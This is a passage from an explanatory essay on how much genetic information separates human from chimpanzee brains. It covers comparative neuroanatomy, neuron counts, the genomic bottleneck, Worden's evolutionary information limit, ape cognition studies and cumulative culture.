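Lamanna, Hervas-Sotomayor and colleagues (2023), in *A lamprey neural cell type atlas*, measured gene activity in about 159,000 individual cells from lamprey brains and matched them to a similar catalogue for mice. Both species have the same main brain divisions, and their cells fall into matching families. For example, the excitatory neurons at the front of a lamprey's brain resemble those at the front of a mouse's more than they resemble neurons further back in the lamprey. But lampreys have no proper cerebellum, the structure that fine-tunes movement in most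 other vertebrates, and they lack the cells that wrap nerve fibres in myelin, an insulating layer that speeds up signals. Lamanna and colleagues conclude that both probably arose after the last common ancestor of lampreys and mice.

#### Dopamine and the choice of actions

The basal ganglia help an animal choose between actions and learn which ones work. Their input arrives at the striatum, which feeds a direct pathway that releases actions and an indirect pathway that holds them back. Dopamine excites the neurons of the direct pathway and inhibits those of the indirect one, so more dopamine makes movement easier. *The Dopaminergic Control of Movement* (Pérez-Fernández, Barandela and Jiménez-López, 2021) reports that lampreys have the same two pathways with the same responses to dopamine. When researchers destroyed a lamprey's dopamine neurons, it moved slowly and stiffly, much like a person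 with Parkinson's disease.

In mammals, dopamine neurons respond first to how striking an event is and a moment later to how rewarding it is. Experiments on lampreys have shown only the first response. When lampreys watched an expanding dot, which looks like an approaching object, their dopamine neurons responded more strongly when the dot expanded faster. Lampreys also have the circuit that in mammals lowers dopamine when an outcome is worse than expected. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues think some reward signalling was probably present in the first vertebrates, but say functional studies still need to test this.

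The connections have changed since then. In lampreys, the basal ganglia send their output mainly to the brainstem, which drives movement directly. In mammals, according to *Circuits regulating pleasure and happiness*, most of the output goes through the thalamus to the cortex, forming a loop. So the mammalian cortex takes part in a selection system much older than its own layered structure.

#### The cortex

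The lamprey forebrain has a region that corresponds to the forerunner of the neocortex. Reptiles have a simple cortex with three layers, and most of the mammalian neocortex has six. Birds have no six-layered neocortex, and many of the corresponding neurons sit in dense clusters instead. Crows and parrots can still solve difficult problems, so six layers aren't essential for flexible behaviour.

Zador dates the basic organisation of the neocortex to about 100 million years ago, when the first placental mammals appeared. He finds no evidence that human brains use any fundamental neurobiological principle that mouse brains lack. Dean, Fan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Biological Blueprints for Next Generation AI Systems* that an Etruscan shrew's brain, which weighs less than a tenth of a gram, follows the same basic plan as a sperm whale's, which weighs more than eight kilograms. These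 broad comparisons of layout could miss a small change in wiring that matters a great deal for learning.

| Feature | Evidence | Approximate minimum age |
|---|---|---|
| Main brain divisions, basal ganglia, dopamine pathways | Lampreys and mammals both have them | 500 million years |
| Myelin and a proper cerebellum | Sharks and mammals have them, lampreys don't | 400 million years |
| A layered cortex | Reptiles and mammals both have one | 300 million years |
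| Six-layered neocortex | All placental mammals have one | 100 million years |

#### Drives and reflexes

Animals also inherit behaviour. Sharks are drawn to blood, and rats avoid the smell of fox urine without having met a fox. In both lampreys and mammals, a part of the midbrain called the tectum turns the animal towards some visual stimuli and away from others. Mice take defensive action when something looms overhead.

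Deer mice give unusually clear evidence that such behaviour can be genetic. Closely related species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and Zador describes an experiment in which young raised by mothers of another species still dug burrows like those of their biological parents. In another of his examples, which is closer to human learning, monkeys that had never seen a face preferred faces when they first saw them. They still had to learn which face belonged to whom, but an innate preference of this kind directs attention to what is worth learning.

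### The genomic bottleneck

Zador calls the mismatch between the small genome and the long list of the brain's connections the genomic bottleneck. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) estimates that the list would take 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits, about 3.5 times his figure. On either estimate, the genome is too small to store the list, so it has to encode rules for forming the connections.

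The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, so a small genome isn't inevitable. Zador suggests that a small one may be an advantage. Rules that have to be short can't include details that suit only one animal in one environment, so they are more likely to be useful in a new environment.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether short rules can carry a specific skill. They used artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple units with adjustable connections. A large network stood for the brain and a much smaller one for the genome. The procedure had four steps:

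1. Train the large network on a task for a short time.
2. Train the small network to predict the strength of each connection in the large one. Its only input is a pair of binary labels, one for each of the two units that the connection joins.
3. Throw away the large network's connections and rebuild them all from the small network's predictions.
4. Repeat the cycle, 500 times in the simplest experiment, and test the rebuilt network before it has any further training.

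The large network for recognising handwritten digits had 636,010 adjustable numbers, 322 times as many as the 1,973 in one of the small networks. The rebuilt network recognised 94% of digits straight away, compared with 98% for a fully trained network without compression and 10% for a randomly connected one.

| Task | Compression | Score before further training | Score after ordinary full training |
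|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

In a simple video game, the network could play nearly as well as a trained one even after compression by about 3,500 times.

The compressed networks scored higher at the start, but in the tests on photographs they learned no faster than a random network that had reached the same score. A network rebuilt for digits was slightly slower than a random one at learning to recognise clothes. The results were better when the tasks were more similar. When only the earliest layer came from the compressed photograph network, a new network needed 3.2 rounds of training to reach 50% on house numbers, compared with 4.8 when the layer was copied without compression.

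In another task, a simulated cheetah had to run as fast as possible. Networks without compression often found odd solutions, such as sliding along on the cheetah's back. Networks compressed about fivefold ran normally and adapted sooner when the researchers raised gravity by 50%. So, at least in this task, compression can remove behaviors that work in only one setting.

The experiments show that short rules can produce specific abilities, but they don't model how evolution found the rules. What the large network learned went directly into the small one, as if parents could pass on their learning through DNA. The compression was also at most a few thousandfold, while Shuvaev and colleagues put the mismatch for the human cortex at 100,000 to a million times. This gap matters less than it seems, because the genome doesn't have to reproduce one exact set of connections. *Decoding the Architecture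 of Living Systems* points out that chance and experience also help determine a brain's wiring.

Some other work uses rules closer to those of development. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes networks in which the rules set only the probability that one type of cell connects to another. Evolving those probabilities in simulation was enough to produce some innate abilities, including control of movement. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), networks grown from a compact set of developmental rules were competent 8.4 times as often as randomly wired ones. Only 65 of the random networks were competent, though, and the two groups also differed in how their connection strengths varied, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

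The brain's wiring takes relatively little information to describe because it has many local connections and few distant ones. *From Caenorhabditis elegans to the Human Connectome* (2014) finds that a region of the human brain connects to about 12% of the other areas on average, compared with 31% in artificial networks with a similar degree of grouping.

In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compare the genome to a generative model, a compressed network that can produce many outputs from a few internal variables. In their account, evolution adjusts the network's connection strengths, and development uses them to produce an organism. Most traits then depend on many parts of the genome, and most parts affect many traits. If they are right, no exact share of the 83 megabytes can be assigned to the brain.

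### Worden's ten million bits

Worden bases his estimate on the number of generations rather than on DNA. Trilobites had complex eyes 540 million years ago, which would have been useless without a brain to process what they saw. He estimates that animals have had about 100 million generations since then. At one bit per generation, with a tenth of that for the brain, the total is 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. He calls this an approximate upper limit on the design information in any animal brain.

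At the same rate, the 250,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees would add 25,000 bits to the human brain. This is 0.25% of the total. Counting only the last two million years, when the human brain grew fastest, gives about 80,000 generations, 8,000 bits and less than 0.1%. (Worden equates two million years with 10,000 generations, which must be a slip, because each generation would last 200 years.)

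His own, more cautious conclusion is that the human addition is at most a few per cent, because he allows that selection on humans may have reached a few bits per generation. Three bits per generation for 80,000 generations would come to 240,000 bits, or 2.4%, if all of them affected the brain.

The 0.25% is less informative about brains than it appears, because it is 250,000 generations divided by 100 million. The same rate applies to both periods and cancels out, so Kimura's rate of 0.29 bits per generation would also give 0.25%.

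If half of all selection on the human lineage acted on the brain, instead of a tenth, the human addition would be 1.25% of the total. The 10 million bits also include information that later evolution discarded, as when burrowing animals lose most of their eyesight. If half of the 10 million bits had been lost, the human share would double. That total is also only as reliable a maximum as the one-bit limit used to calculate it.

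### The ratio of the new to the old

The inherited and added information can also be compared using DNA. To match Worden's assumption, the brain-only rows below use 8 megabytes for the inherited information, a tenth of the Zoonomia ceiling.

| Measure | Inherited | Added or changed on the human lineage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on the brain at 0.1 bits per generation | 10 million bits | 25,000 bits | 0.25% |
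| Substitutions in conserved DNA, whole body | 155 million letters | 300,000–700,000 letters | 0.2–0.5% |
| Selected information, 10,000 brain differences | 8 MB | 2.5 kB | 0.03% |
| Patch, 10,000 brain differences | 8 MB | 26 kB | 0.3% |
| Patch, 100,000 brain differences | 8 MB | 220 kB | About 3% |
| DNA that became useful, outside protein-coding sequence | 220 million letters | 3.5–8 million letters | 1.6–3.5% |

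The last row uses the half-life from Rands and colleagues. If half of the useful non-coding DNA turns over in 127 million years, about 3.5% of it should have become useful in the 6.5 million years since the split. Measuring time in substitutions instead of years gives 1.6%, because the human lineage has accumulated them more slowly than Rands and colleagues assumed. Both figures apply a trend measured between much more distantly related mammals to a short period, and they cover the whole body rather than just the brain. They also count every letter in a stretch that became useful, although selection may have changed only a few of them.

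All of the ratios are below 4%, but the highest is about 100 times the lowest. The patch rows are somewhat too high because a patch records the position of each change, while the 8 megabytes include no positions. The three rows that use 8 megabytes would fall to a fifth of their values if the brain's share of the conserved DNA were half instead of a tenth, and would quadruple if conserved letters held an average of half a bit each instead of 2 bits.

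Mixing measures can produce almost any answer. Dividing the 220-kilobyte patch by Worden's 1.25 megabytes gives 18%, but that figure has no clear meaning because it compares the length of a list of DNA changes with an estimate of what selection achieved. Description length can't supply a ratio, because nobody can write a full description of how an ape's or a human's brain works. A small ratio also doesn't show by itself that the last step was simple.

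Conservation across mammals also misses DNA that became important more recently, in the primate ancestors of humans and chimpanzees. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* compares the 101 million letters most conserved across mammals with an equally large set conserved across 43 primates. Only about 47 million letters are in both. Part of the mismatch arises because the primate method scores stretches of DNA instead of single letters. But some of the rest is probably DNA that became important in primates long before the split from chimpanzees. Including it would make the inherited part larger and the human share even smaller.

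## What changed in the brain and in how humans learn?

The genetic differences that affect the brain have to explain the actual differences between the two species, and some traits famous for setting humans apart differ less than commonly believed or are found in all large primates. The most obvious difference is brain size. An adult human brain weighs about 1.3 to 1.5 kilograms and a chimpanzee's about 400 grams. Weight alone means little, since a cow's brain also weighs about 400 grams, so neuroscientists prefer to compare numbers of neurons.

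### Counting neurons

Most of these numbers come from the isotropic fractionator, a method Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005. Researchers cut a brain into regions and grind each one in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They stir the nuclei into an even suspension and count them in a few tiny samples. If a ten-thousandth of a millilitre holds 80 nuclei and the suspension fills 100 millilitres, the region had about 80 million cells. An antibody to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, shows what share of the cells were neurons, though it misses the few types that lack NeuN. Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014), in *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, used two versions of the method on the visual cortex of one half of a chimpanzee's brain and counted cells in thin slices of the other half. All three methods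 gave similar totals of about a billion cells.

Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009) applied the method to the brains of four men and got an average of 86 billion neurons. Only about 16 billion, or 19%, were in the cerebral cortex, although the cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass. Most of the rest were small, tightly packed neurons in the cerebellum.

The usual figure of 28 billion neurons for the whole chimpanzee brain is a prediction from brain size, but researchers have measured samples of the cortex. Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, sampled 742 places and estimated 3.7 billion neurons in one hemisphere, or about 7.4 billion in both. Herculano-Houzel gives a similar figure of six to seven billion in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region, the Hallmark* (2016),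 and nine billion for gorillas and orangutans.

| | Human | Chimpanzee | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 1.3–1.5 kg | About 0.4 kg | 3.2–3.8 |
| Neurons, whole brain | 67–86 billion (averages of two samples) | 28 billion (predicted) | 2.4–3.1 |
| Neurons, cortex | 10–21 billion (averages of three samples) | 7.4 billion (one animal) | 1.4–2.8 |

The human figures vary because the samples are small. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that an average from four brains is only reliable to within 3.18 standard errors. With a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, the true average for men could lie anywhere from 73 to 99 billion neurons. The same method gave an average of 67 billion in five women aged 71 to 84, with the true average between 61 and 73 billion, so the two ranges barely touch. The women's brains were lighter, which would explain over half of the gap if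 neurons increased in proportion to weight, but the heavier brains among the five did not have more neurons. Lent, whose group counted the neurons in the women's brains, has defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025).

*The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the human cortex, with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Individual people ranged from 7.2 to 32 billion, so the lowest human count is slightly below the count for the one chimpanzee. Some of that spread must come from differences in method. But if even a few of the low counts are right, the number of cortical neurons can't fully explain what people can learn.

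### Is the human brain a scaled-up primate brain?

According to Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *In the Light of Evolution*, a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as large, because the neurons get bigger and further apart, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as large. A rodent brain of 1.5 kilograms would therefore have about 12 billion neurons, about a seventh as many as a human brain.

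She finds that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass, and the expected ratio of neurons in the cerebellum to neurons in the cortex. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that the ratio of cortical neurons to neurons in the rest of the brain, excluding the cerebellum, is also as expected, and that some other primates have a higher ratio. On this view, humans are unusual mainly in having the largest brain among primates.

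This is a loose statement about proportions. Reported human averages range from 67 to 86 billion neurons, so a 20% departure from the rule would be hard to see.

A second objection concerns body size. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, combined data on living and fossil species. They found that brain size relative to body size shifted when hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) diverged from other primates, and again when humans and Neanderthals diverged from other hominins. Between these shifts, brain size increased at an accelerating rate. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, argued that the results of such comparisons depend on which species they include. Compared with her sample of primates, the human brain was within 10% of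 the size expected for the body, while the great apes had unusually large bodies. She notes that capuchin monkeys have larger brains for their size than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests.

Both sides can be right, because one compares brain size with body size and the other compares the number of neurons with brain size. The second comparison matters more for the genome. If the human brain keeps the primate proportions, the genetic changes only had to make the existing growth process produce more.

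Researchers have also long argued about the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the cortex, which is important for planning. Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, found that it holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) measured volume instead. They found that the prefrontal share of grey matter, which contains most of the neurons' cell bodies, is 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. The white matter beneath the prefrontal cortex, which consists of long fibres between areas, takes up 1.7 times as large a share of all white matter in humans. The two groups drew the boundary of the prefrontal region differently, which explains part of the disagreement. But a region can gain connections without gaining a larger share of the neurons, so the white matter result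 may be a real difference.

#### When the brain grew

Herculano-Houzel's rule also gives rough neuron counts for extinct species, based on the volume of their skulls. *Australopithecus*, which walked upright in Africa between about four and two million years ago, would have had 27 to 35 billion neurons, about as many as living great apes. *Homo erectus* would have had about 62 billion, and Neanderthals 76 to 90 billion, about as many as living people. So most of the increase came in the last two million years or so.

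A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so 60 billion extra neurons would need about 360, which a great ape would struggle to get from its diet. Cooking releases more energy from food and makes it faster to eat, and Herculano-Houzel suggests that it made the brain's later growth possible. If so, a learned skill was one of the conditions for a genetic change.

### Slower maturation

Human brains also take longer to mature. According to *Exploring the singularity of human neurons*, neurons take about 5 to 10 years to form their synapses in humans, months in macaques and weeks in mice. *Humans have a longer period of cortical maturation across depth and hierarchy* also found slower maturation in humans than in macaques, using a ratio of two kinds of MRI signal that tracks myelin. In both species, sensory and movement areas matured first and areas that combine information matured last,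 but in humans the process continued well into adulthood.

Chimpanzees are the better comparison, but the evidence on them is thinner. *Evolutionary game model of migraine based on the human brain hypersensitivity*, which cites the results secondhand, reports that the activity of genes involved in forming synapses peaks before the age of one in chimpanzees and as late as five in humans. It also reports that myelination ends at 10 years in chimpanzees and 30 in humans.

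Many neuroscientists connect slow maturation with learning because it gives experience longer to shape synapses while they are forming and changing. But human infants do not develop more slowly than chimpanzees in every respect. *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* reviews a test of newborns in their first 30 days, in which captive chimpanzees differed from human babies in only one of 25 traits, muscle tone. Chimpanzees sit, stand and walk earlier, but their fine hand movements and social behaviour develop at about the same pace as a child's.

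Even the timing of synapse development is disputed. Most comparisons across species combine results from different techniques, each with its own errors. *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* used electron microscopes to examine synapses in mice and macaques directly, and found that they form at similar rates and at similar times after birth, although macaques live much longer. The experiment did not include humans or apes, so human synapses may still mature slowly, but the result weakens the idea that synapses always mature more slowly in longer-lived species.

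### Matching the cells

Suresh, Crow and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative single-cell transcriptomic analysis of primate brains highlights human-specific regulatory evolution*, measured gene activity in 574,156 individual cell nuclei from one area of the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. They grouped each species' cells by their patterns of gene activity and matched the groups between species. All five species shared 57 cell types, which contained over 80% of each species' groups.

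The group then asked which genes were active in different cell types in humans than in other primates. For each of 14,131 genes, they listed its activity in all 57 cell types in one species and compared that list with the lists for every gene in another species. A gene scores 0.99 if its counterpart is among the 1% of genes with the most similar lists. The average score was 0.93 between humans and great apes, and 0.8 between humans and marmosets.

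Even so, 3,383 genes, or 24%, had a clearly different pattern of activity in humans in at least one broad class of cells. Nearly half of these differed only in glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells. To find out which differences might change what a gene does, the researchers compared its partners, the genes whose activity rises and falls with its own, across 19 animal species. Only 139 of the 3,383 had the same partners in the other animals but different ones in humans. These genes also tolerate damage better than most, which suggests that some of them changed because natural selection had stopped preserving them.

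Jorstad, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features*, studied the same brain area in the same five species and found a human-specific pattern in only a few hundred genes. Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas had very similar mixtures of cell types, arranged in the same layers. One type of deep-layer neuron, which connects areas of cortex with each other, occurs in very different proportions in macaques and marmosets than in humans, chimpanzees and gorillas. But gene activity in neurons changed faster on the human lineage than on the others.

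So the number of human-specific genes in this one area is between about 140 and 3,400, depending on how strict the definition is. Neither study found a major type of neuron that only humans have. Both used adult tissue, though, and Duński and Pękowska (2022), in *Keeping the balance*, note that gene activity in humans and macaques differs most early in development. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* found that gene activity in progenitor cells varied more between cell types than between species. Among the 500 most variable genes, the main pattern separated cell types and accounted for 50% of the variation, while the second separated humans from chimpanzees and accounted for 19%. Several genes that were more active in human basal radial glia, a type of basal progenitor, affect the shape of the cell and its projections.

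### Long-range connections

Some changes in wiring follow from size alone. As the primate cortex gains neurons, the number that send a long-range fibre into the white matter grows more slowly, in proportion to *N*<sup>0.841</sup>, where *N* is the number of cortical neurons. If the human cortex has 2.2 times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, about 1.9 times as many should have a long-range fibre, so the proportion that have one falls by 12%. A larger cortex therefore has proportionally more local connections, and its groups of neurons work more independently of each other.

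Other changes may go beyond scaling. *The evolution of the arcuate fasciculus revealed with comparative DTI* (Rilling, Glasser and colleagues, 2008) used brain scans to trace a bundle of fibres between the frontal and temporal lobes that is important for language. The bundle extends strongly into the middle and lower temporal lobe in humans, but that part is much smaller in chimpanzees and absent or nearly so in macaques. *Spatial organization of neurons* (Semendeferi, 2011) found that neurons at the very front of the brain are more widely spaced in humans than in apes, which leaves more room for connections. But the trend began earlier, since neurons in the chimpanzee prefrontal cortex already have more elaborate branches than those elsewhere in its cortex (*Dendritic morphology of pyramidal neurons in the chimpanzee neocortex*).

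The tethering hypothesis, which Duński and Pękowska review, connects the two kinds of change. According to this hypothesis, chemical signals in the embryo and input from the senses keep a small cortex organised around its sensory areas. When the cortex expanded quickly, the regions between those areas were left far from these influences and connected with each other instead, forming new networks. Nobody has tested this directly in humans. If it is right, growth produced much of the new wiring without separate genetic instructions.

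### Toddlers and apes

Differences in anatomy don't show what a brain can learn. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks were about the physical world, like following a reward under moving cups, choosing the larger of two amounts of food, or using a stick to reach something. Six were social, like copying how someone opens a tube, or finding a reward by following a pointing hand.

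On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time, and orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children were right about 74% of the time, and both ape species between 33% and 36%. At that age a child already has nearly all the neurons she will ever have, probably two or three times as many as a chimpanzee. The children outperformed chimpanzees only on the social tasks, which suggests that extra neurons don't make a brain better at everything. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that, early in life, children develop skills for learning from other people and use them to acquire everything else.

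The test has several weaknesses. Many of the physical tasks ask for a choice between two or three options, so guessing gets a third to a half of them right, which makes differences between species harder to see. Frans de Waal, Christophe Boesch and others objected in 2008 that humans tested every subject, so the children dealt with their own species and the apes did not. The same experimenters ran the physical tasks, where the chimpanzees did well, so being tested by another species can't account for the whole gap. But only the social tasks required the apes to understand a human's gestures.

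Upbringing also affects how well apes do on these tasks. Russell, Lyn and colleagues (2011), in *The role of socio-communicative rearing environments*, gave similar tasks to a small group of apes that people had raised with constant communication. These apes did much better than apes raised in ordinary zoos and laboratories, especially on the communication tasks, and scored about as well as the children tested in 2007. So part of the gap on those tasks came from differences in how the children and the sanctuary apes were raised.

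*Old World monkeys compare to apes in the primate cognition test battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) tested macaques and baboons. The monkeys did about as well as the great apes on most tasks, and no worse on the social ones, although a macaque has only about 6.4 billion neurons. Either brain size matters less than it seems, or the battery is poor at detecting what a larger brain is good for. Short tasks for toddlers can't measure what children learn later, such as counting or planning a journey.

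### Learning what others have discovered

Cumulative culture is knowledge that improves over generations, as each one learns what the last one knew and adds to it. No single person invents a bow, a boat or a number system from scratch. Chimpanzees also have local traditions, such as cracking nuts with stones, but most of these seem simple enough for one animal to work out.

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture*, gave chimpanzees and nursery-school children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In five of eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children who did best were taught by other children, copied them and received rewards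 from them. The chimpanzees hardly did any of these things.

Children also copy steps that are clearly useless. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees and children*, showed chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get food out of a box, including some steps that did nothing. When the box was transparent and the useless steps were obvious, the chimpanzees left them out but the children repeated them. Copying everything can help a learner acquire techniques whose purpose neither she nor her teacher understands.

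Chimpanzees can learn things from each other that they don't discover on their own. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues left a puzzle box with 66 chimpanzees in Zambia for three months, and none solved it. After the researchers trained one animal in each group, 14 others learned the solution (*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, 2024). The difference between humans and chimpanzees is probably one of degree, in how often and how accurately they copy.

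Small differences in how reliably people learn from one another can greatly change how many techniques a community keeps. Suppose a community invents one technique per generation and passes on a fraction *f* of those it already has. The number it can sustain is 1/(1 − *f*), which is 2 if it passes on half, 10 at 90%, and 100 at 99%, although each learner at 99% is only a tenth better than at 90%. Using a fuller model in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) also found that small improvements in copying could start a lasting accumulation, and that the rate of new invention hardly mattered.

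Much of the gap between an adult human and an adult chimpanzee therefore consists of what the human has learned from others. Joseph Henrich argues this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), partly from the example of lost explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha also ate, but did not prepare it in the way that makes it safe. They had large brains and a strong reason to solve the problem, but lacked the knowledge that local people had built up over several thousand years. Writing is also a product of learning from others, since people have had it for only about 5,000 years and their ancestors before then had nearly the same genes.

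Culture can't be the whole explanation, since chimpanzees raised in human homes do not acquire human culture. Even the apes in the 2011 study, which did as well as toddlers, did not learn what those toddlers had learned by age six. The genetic changes must have produced a brain that can learn human culture from other people.

### How much each change asks of the genome

The increase in **brain size** probably required little genetic change. One extra round of cell division can double the number of neurons, so tripling it would take about 1.6 rounds. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation, which extend the period of growth before birth, may explain much of the increase. Tests of single enhancers and genes support this, and if each change had an effect as large as the one measured for HARE5, a few dozen would be enough. A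 larger brain also needs other changes, for instance in the pelvis and the diet, but those don't count as brain-relevant differences.

**Longer development** in humans seems more likely to have come from several separate changes, perhaps dozens, than from one. The formation of neurons, synapses and myelin slowed by different factors, and *SRGAP2C* delays the development of neurons' spines without affecting a general clock. A single change to such a clock could still have stretched the whole schedule, and the imaging results fit this, because brain areas mature in the same order in humans and macaques.

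The genetic information needed for **new circuits** is the hardest to estimate. If brain growth alone reorganised the connections, as the tethering hypothesis proposes, they needed almost no extra information. If each new pathway needed its own signals to guide fibres, the genome needed new rules, which could have taken thousands of changes. The few hundred genes with human-specific activity in adult cortex don't show which is right, because one mutation can alter the activity of many genes, and a gene's activity can change without affecting wiring.

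**A stronger tendency to learn from others** could come from small changes to existing drives, such as more interest in faces, more patience with strangers, or more pleasure in doing what someone else does. Foxes show how fast something like this can evolve. Hare, Plyusnina and colleagues (*Social cognitive evolution in captive foxes*, 2005) tested cubs from a Russian population bred for tameness for 45 years. The cubs followed a human's pointing as well as dog puppies did, and better than cubs from an unselected population. Following a pointing finger is a small part of human social learning, and the breeding was far stricter than selection in the wild. But it produced a measurable change in about 45 generations, compared with the 250,000 generations since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Nobody has yet identified the DNA differences behind human social learning.

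The last account also reduces what the genome must contain. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimate, in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, that an English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits of language, mostly word meanings. That is almost 60 times the size of the 26-kilobyte patch for the middle estimate of 10,000 differences. The figures measure different things, but people have to learn words from others, and the genome needs to supply only a brain that will learn them.

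The four demands can't simply be added together, because one mutation may meet several of them, as *SRGAP2C* does for slower maturation and new connections.

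## Does a small genetic difference mean that the last step was simple?

On the middle estimate, natural selection supplied at most about 2.5 kilobytes of the difference between a human brain and the brain of the last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Yet children learn to speak and chimpanzees don't. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Behold the Talking Chimp*, called it "a pretty neat trick" for evolution to get language out of changes to about 1.5% of the genome's letters. It is tempting to conclude that the trick must have been a simple one. Written out, the reasoning is:

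1. Few bits separate the two brains.
2. The difference in what the two brains can learn is very large.
3. A change that takes few bits to write down is a simple change.
4. Therefore the last step was a simple change to a learning system that apes already had.

The conclusion depends on the third line, which people seldom state. A change can be short to write down, quick for evolution to find, or easy for an engineer to build without an ape brain to start from, and a count of bits measures only how short it is.

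### What a few kilobytes can hold

Plain English text takes about one byte per character, so 2.5 kilobytes is about 400 words. The 26-kilobyte patch for the same 10,000 differences is about 4,000 words. The general bound on selection would allow about 450 kilobytes for the brain, as much text as a novel. Weakly selected sites could account for part of that without appearing in any catalogue. A million sites with 0.088 bits each, as in the earlier simulation, would hold 11 kilobytes.

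Probably only a few kilobytes of genetic information separate human from chimpanzee brains, but this is not certain. We can be more confident that the addition is small compared with what was already there. Even 450 kilobytes would be only about 6% of the 8 megabytes that a tenth of the conserved genome could hold.

A few kilobytes can also specify a lot. For example, nanoGPT, a program by Andrej Karpathy, defines and trains a language model in about 600 lines of code, or roughly 30 kilobytes. It is that short because it relies on large software libraries, much as the human-specific DNA relies on the rest of the genome. A small genetic change could therefore encode a new learning rule, but not a vocabulary or a body of knowledge.

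The bits that selection chose may also be only part of what matters. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this objection in the comments on *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, comparing the genome to a program in which the programmer sets a few bits and many others arise at random. The chosen bits alone might not be enough to rebuild such a program, because it also depends on the random ones. Similarly, a DNA letter that spread by luck on the human lineage may have become essential once a later, favoured change depended on it. The functional difference between the brains can therefore be more complex than the selected information suggests.

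### Worden's argument against a language organ

The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that children are born with a specialised faculty for grammar. Earlier versions of his theory included many detailed rules in this faculty, and chimpanzees have nothing like it. If the rules are encoded in the genome, they must have evolved by natural selection after the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

Worden thinks his speed limit on evolution means that language must run mainly on abilities that apes already had. He estimates that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates, and that the larger human brain has more circuits but hardly any new kinds of circuit. *The origin of the human language faculty* similarly concludes from Worden's 1995 paper that the number of genes specific to a language organ must be rather small. Franchini and Pollard note that chimpanzees also have the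 main brain areas that control language in humans, which fits this view.

Worden's argument is strong against a large language faculty that evolved from nothing, but weak against a small one that evolved by modifying existing circuits. If grammar needs 50 innate constraints, and selection can set up each one with 100 bits of adjustments to existing circuits, the total is 5,000 bits, or 625 bytes. That is about a fifth of the 3 kilobytes that Worden's limit allows the brain since the human-chimpanzee split. The 100 bits is a guess, and the true number depends on how much existing circuits can already do.

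In *The Language Instinct*, Steven Pinker argues that natural selection built an innate faculty for language. He stresses that grammar, unlike other animals' calls, combines a limited set of elements into an unlimited number of sentences, each with a meaning that follows from its parts. In other primates, older structures outside the cerebral cortex control calls. These differences make it harder to argue that language only expanded an ape's ability to communicate, but the abilities that language reused may have served other purposes.

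Worden's own explanation is that people used language to show off their intelligence. In *The evolution of language by sexual selection*, he argues that modern language helps survival only slightly more than a simpler language would, yet needs a larger brain that uses more energy. He therefore proposes that natural selection favoured early language because it helped people work together, and that mate choice later drove it much further. *A Unified Theory of Language* (2025) repeats the proposal and adds that people exchanged meanings by gesture before they spoke.

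Worden allows up to two million years for the last step, which is about 80,000 generations, not the 10,000 he gives. At a tenth of a bit per generation for the brain, the limit for everything that evolved in the brain over that time is a kilobyte, not 125 bytes. The correction helps his account, but it also allows more genetic information for a specialised faculty.

### Could one mutation have produced merge?

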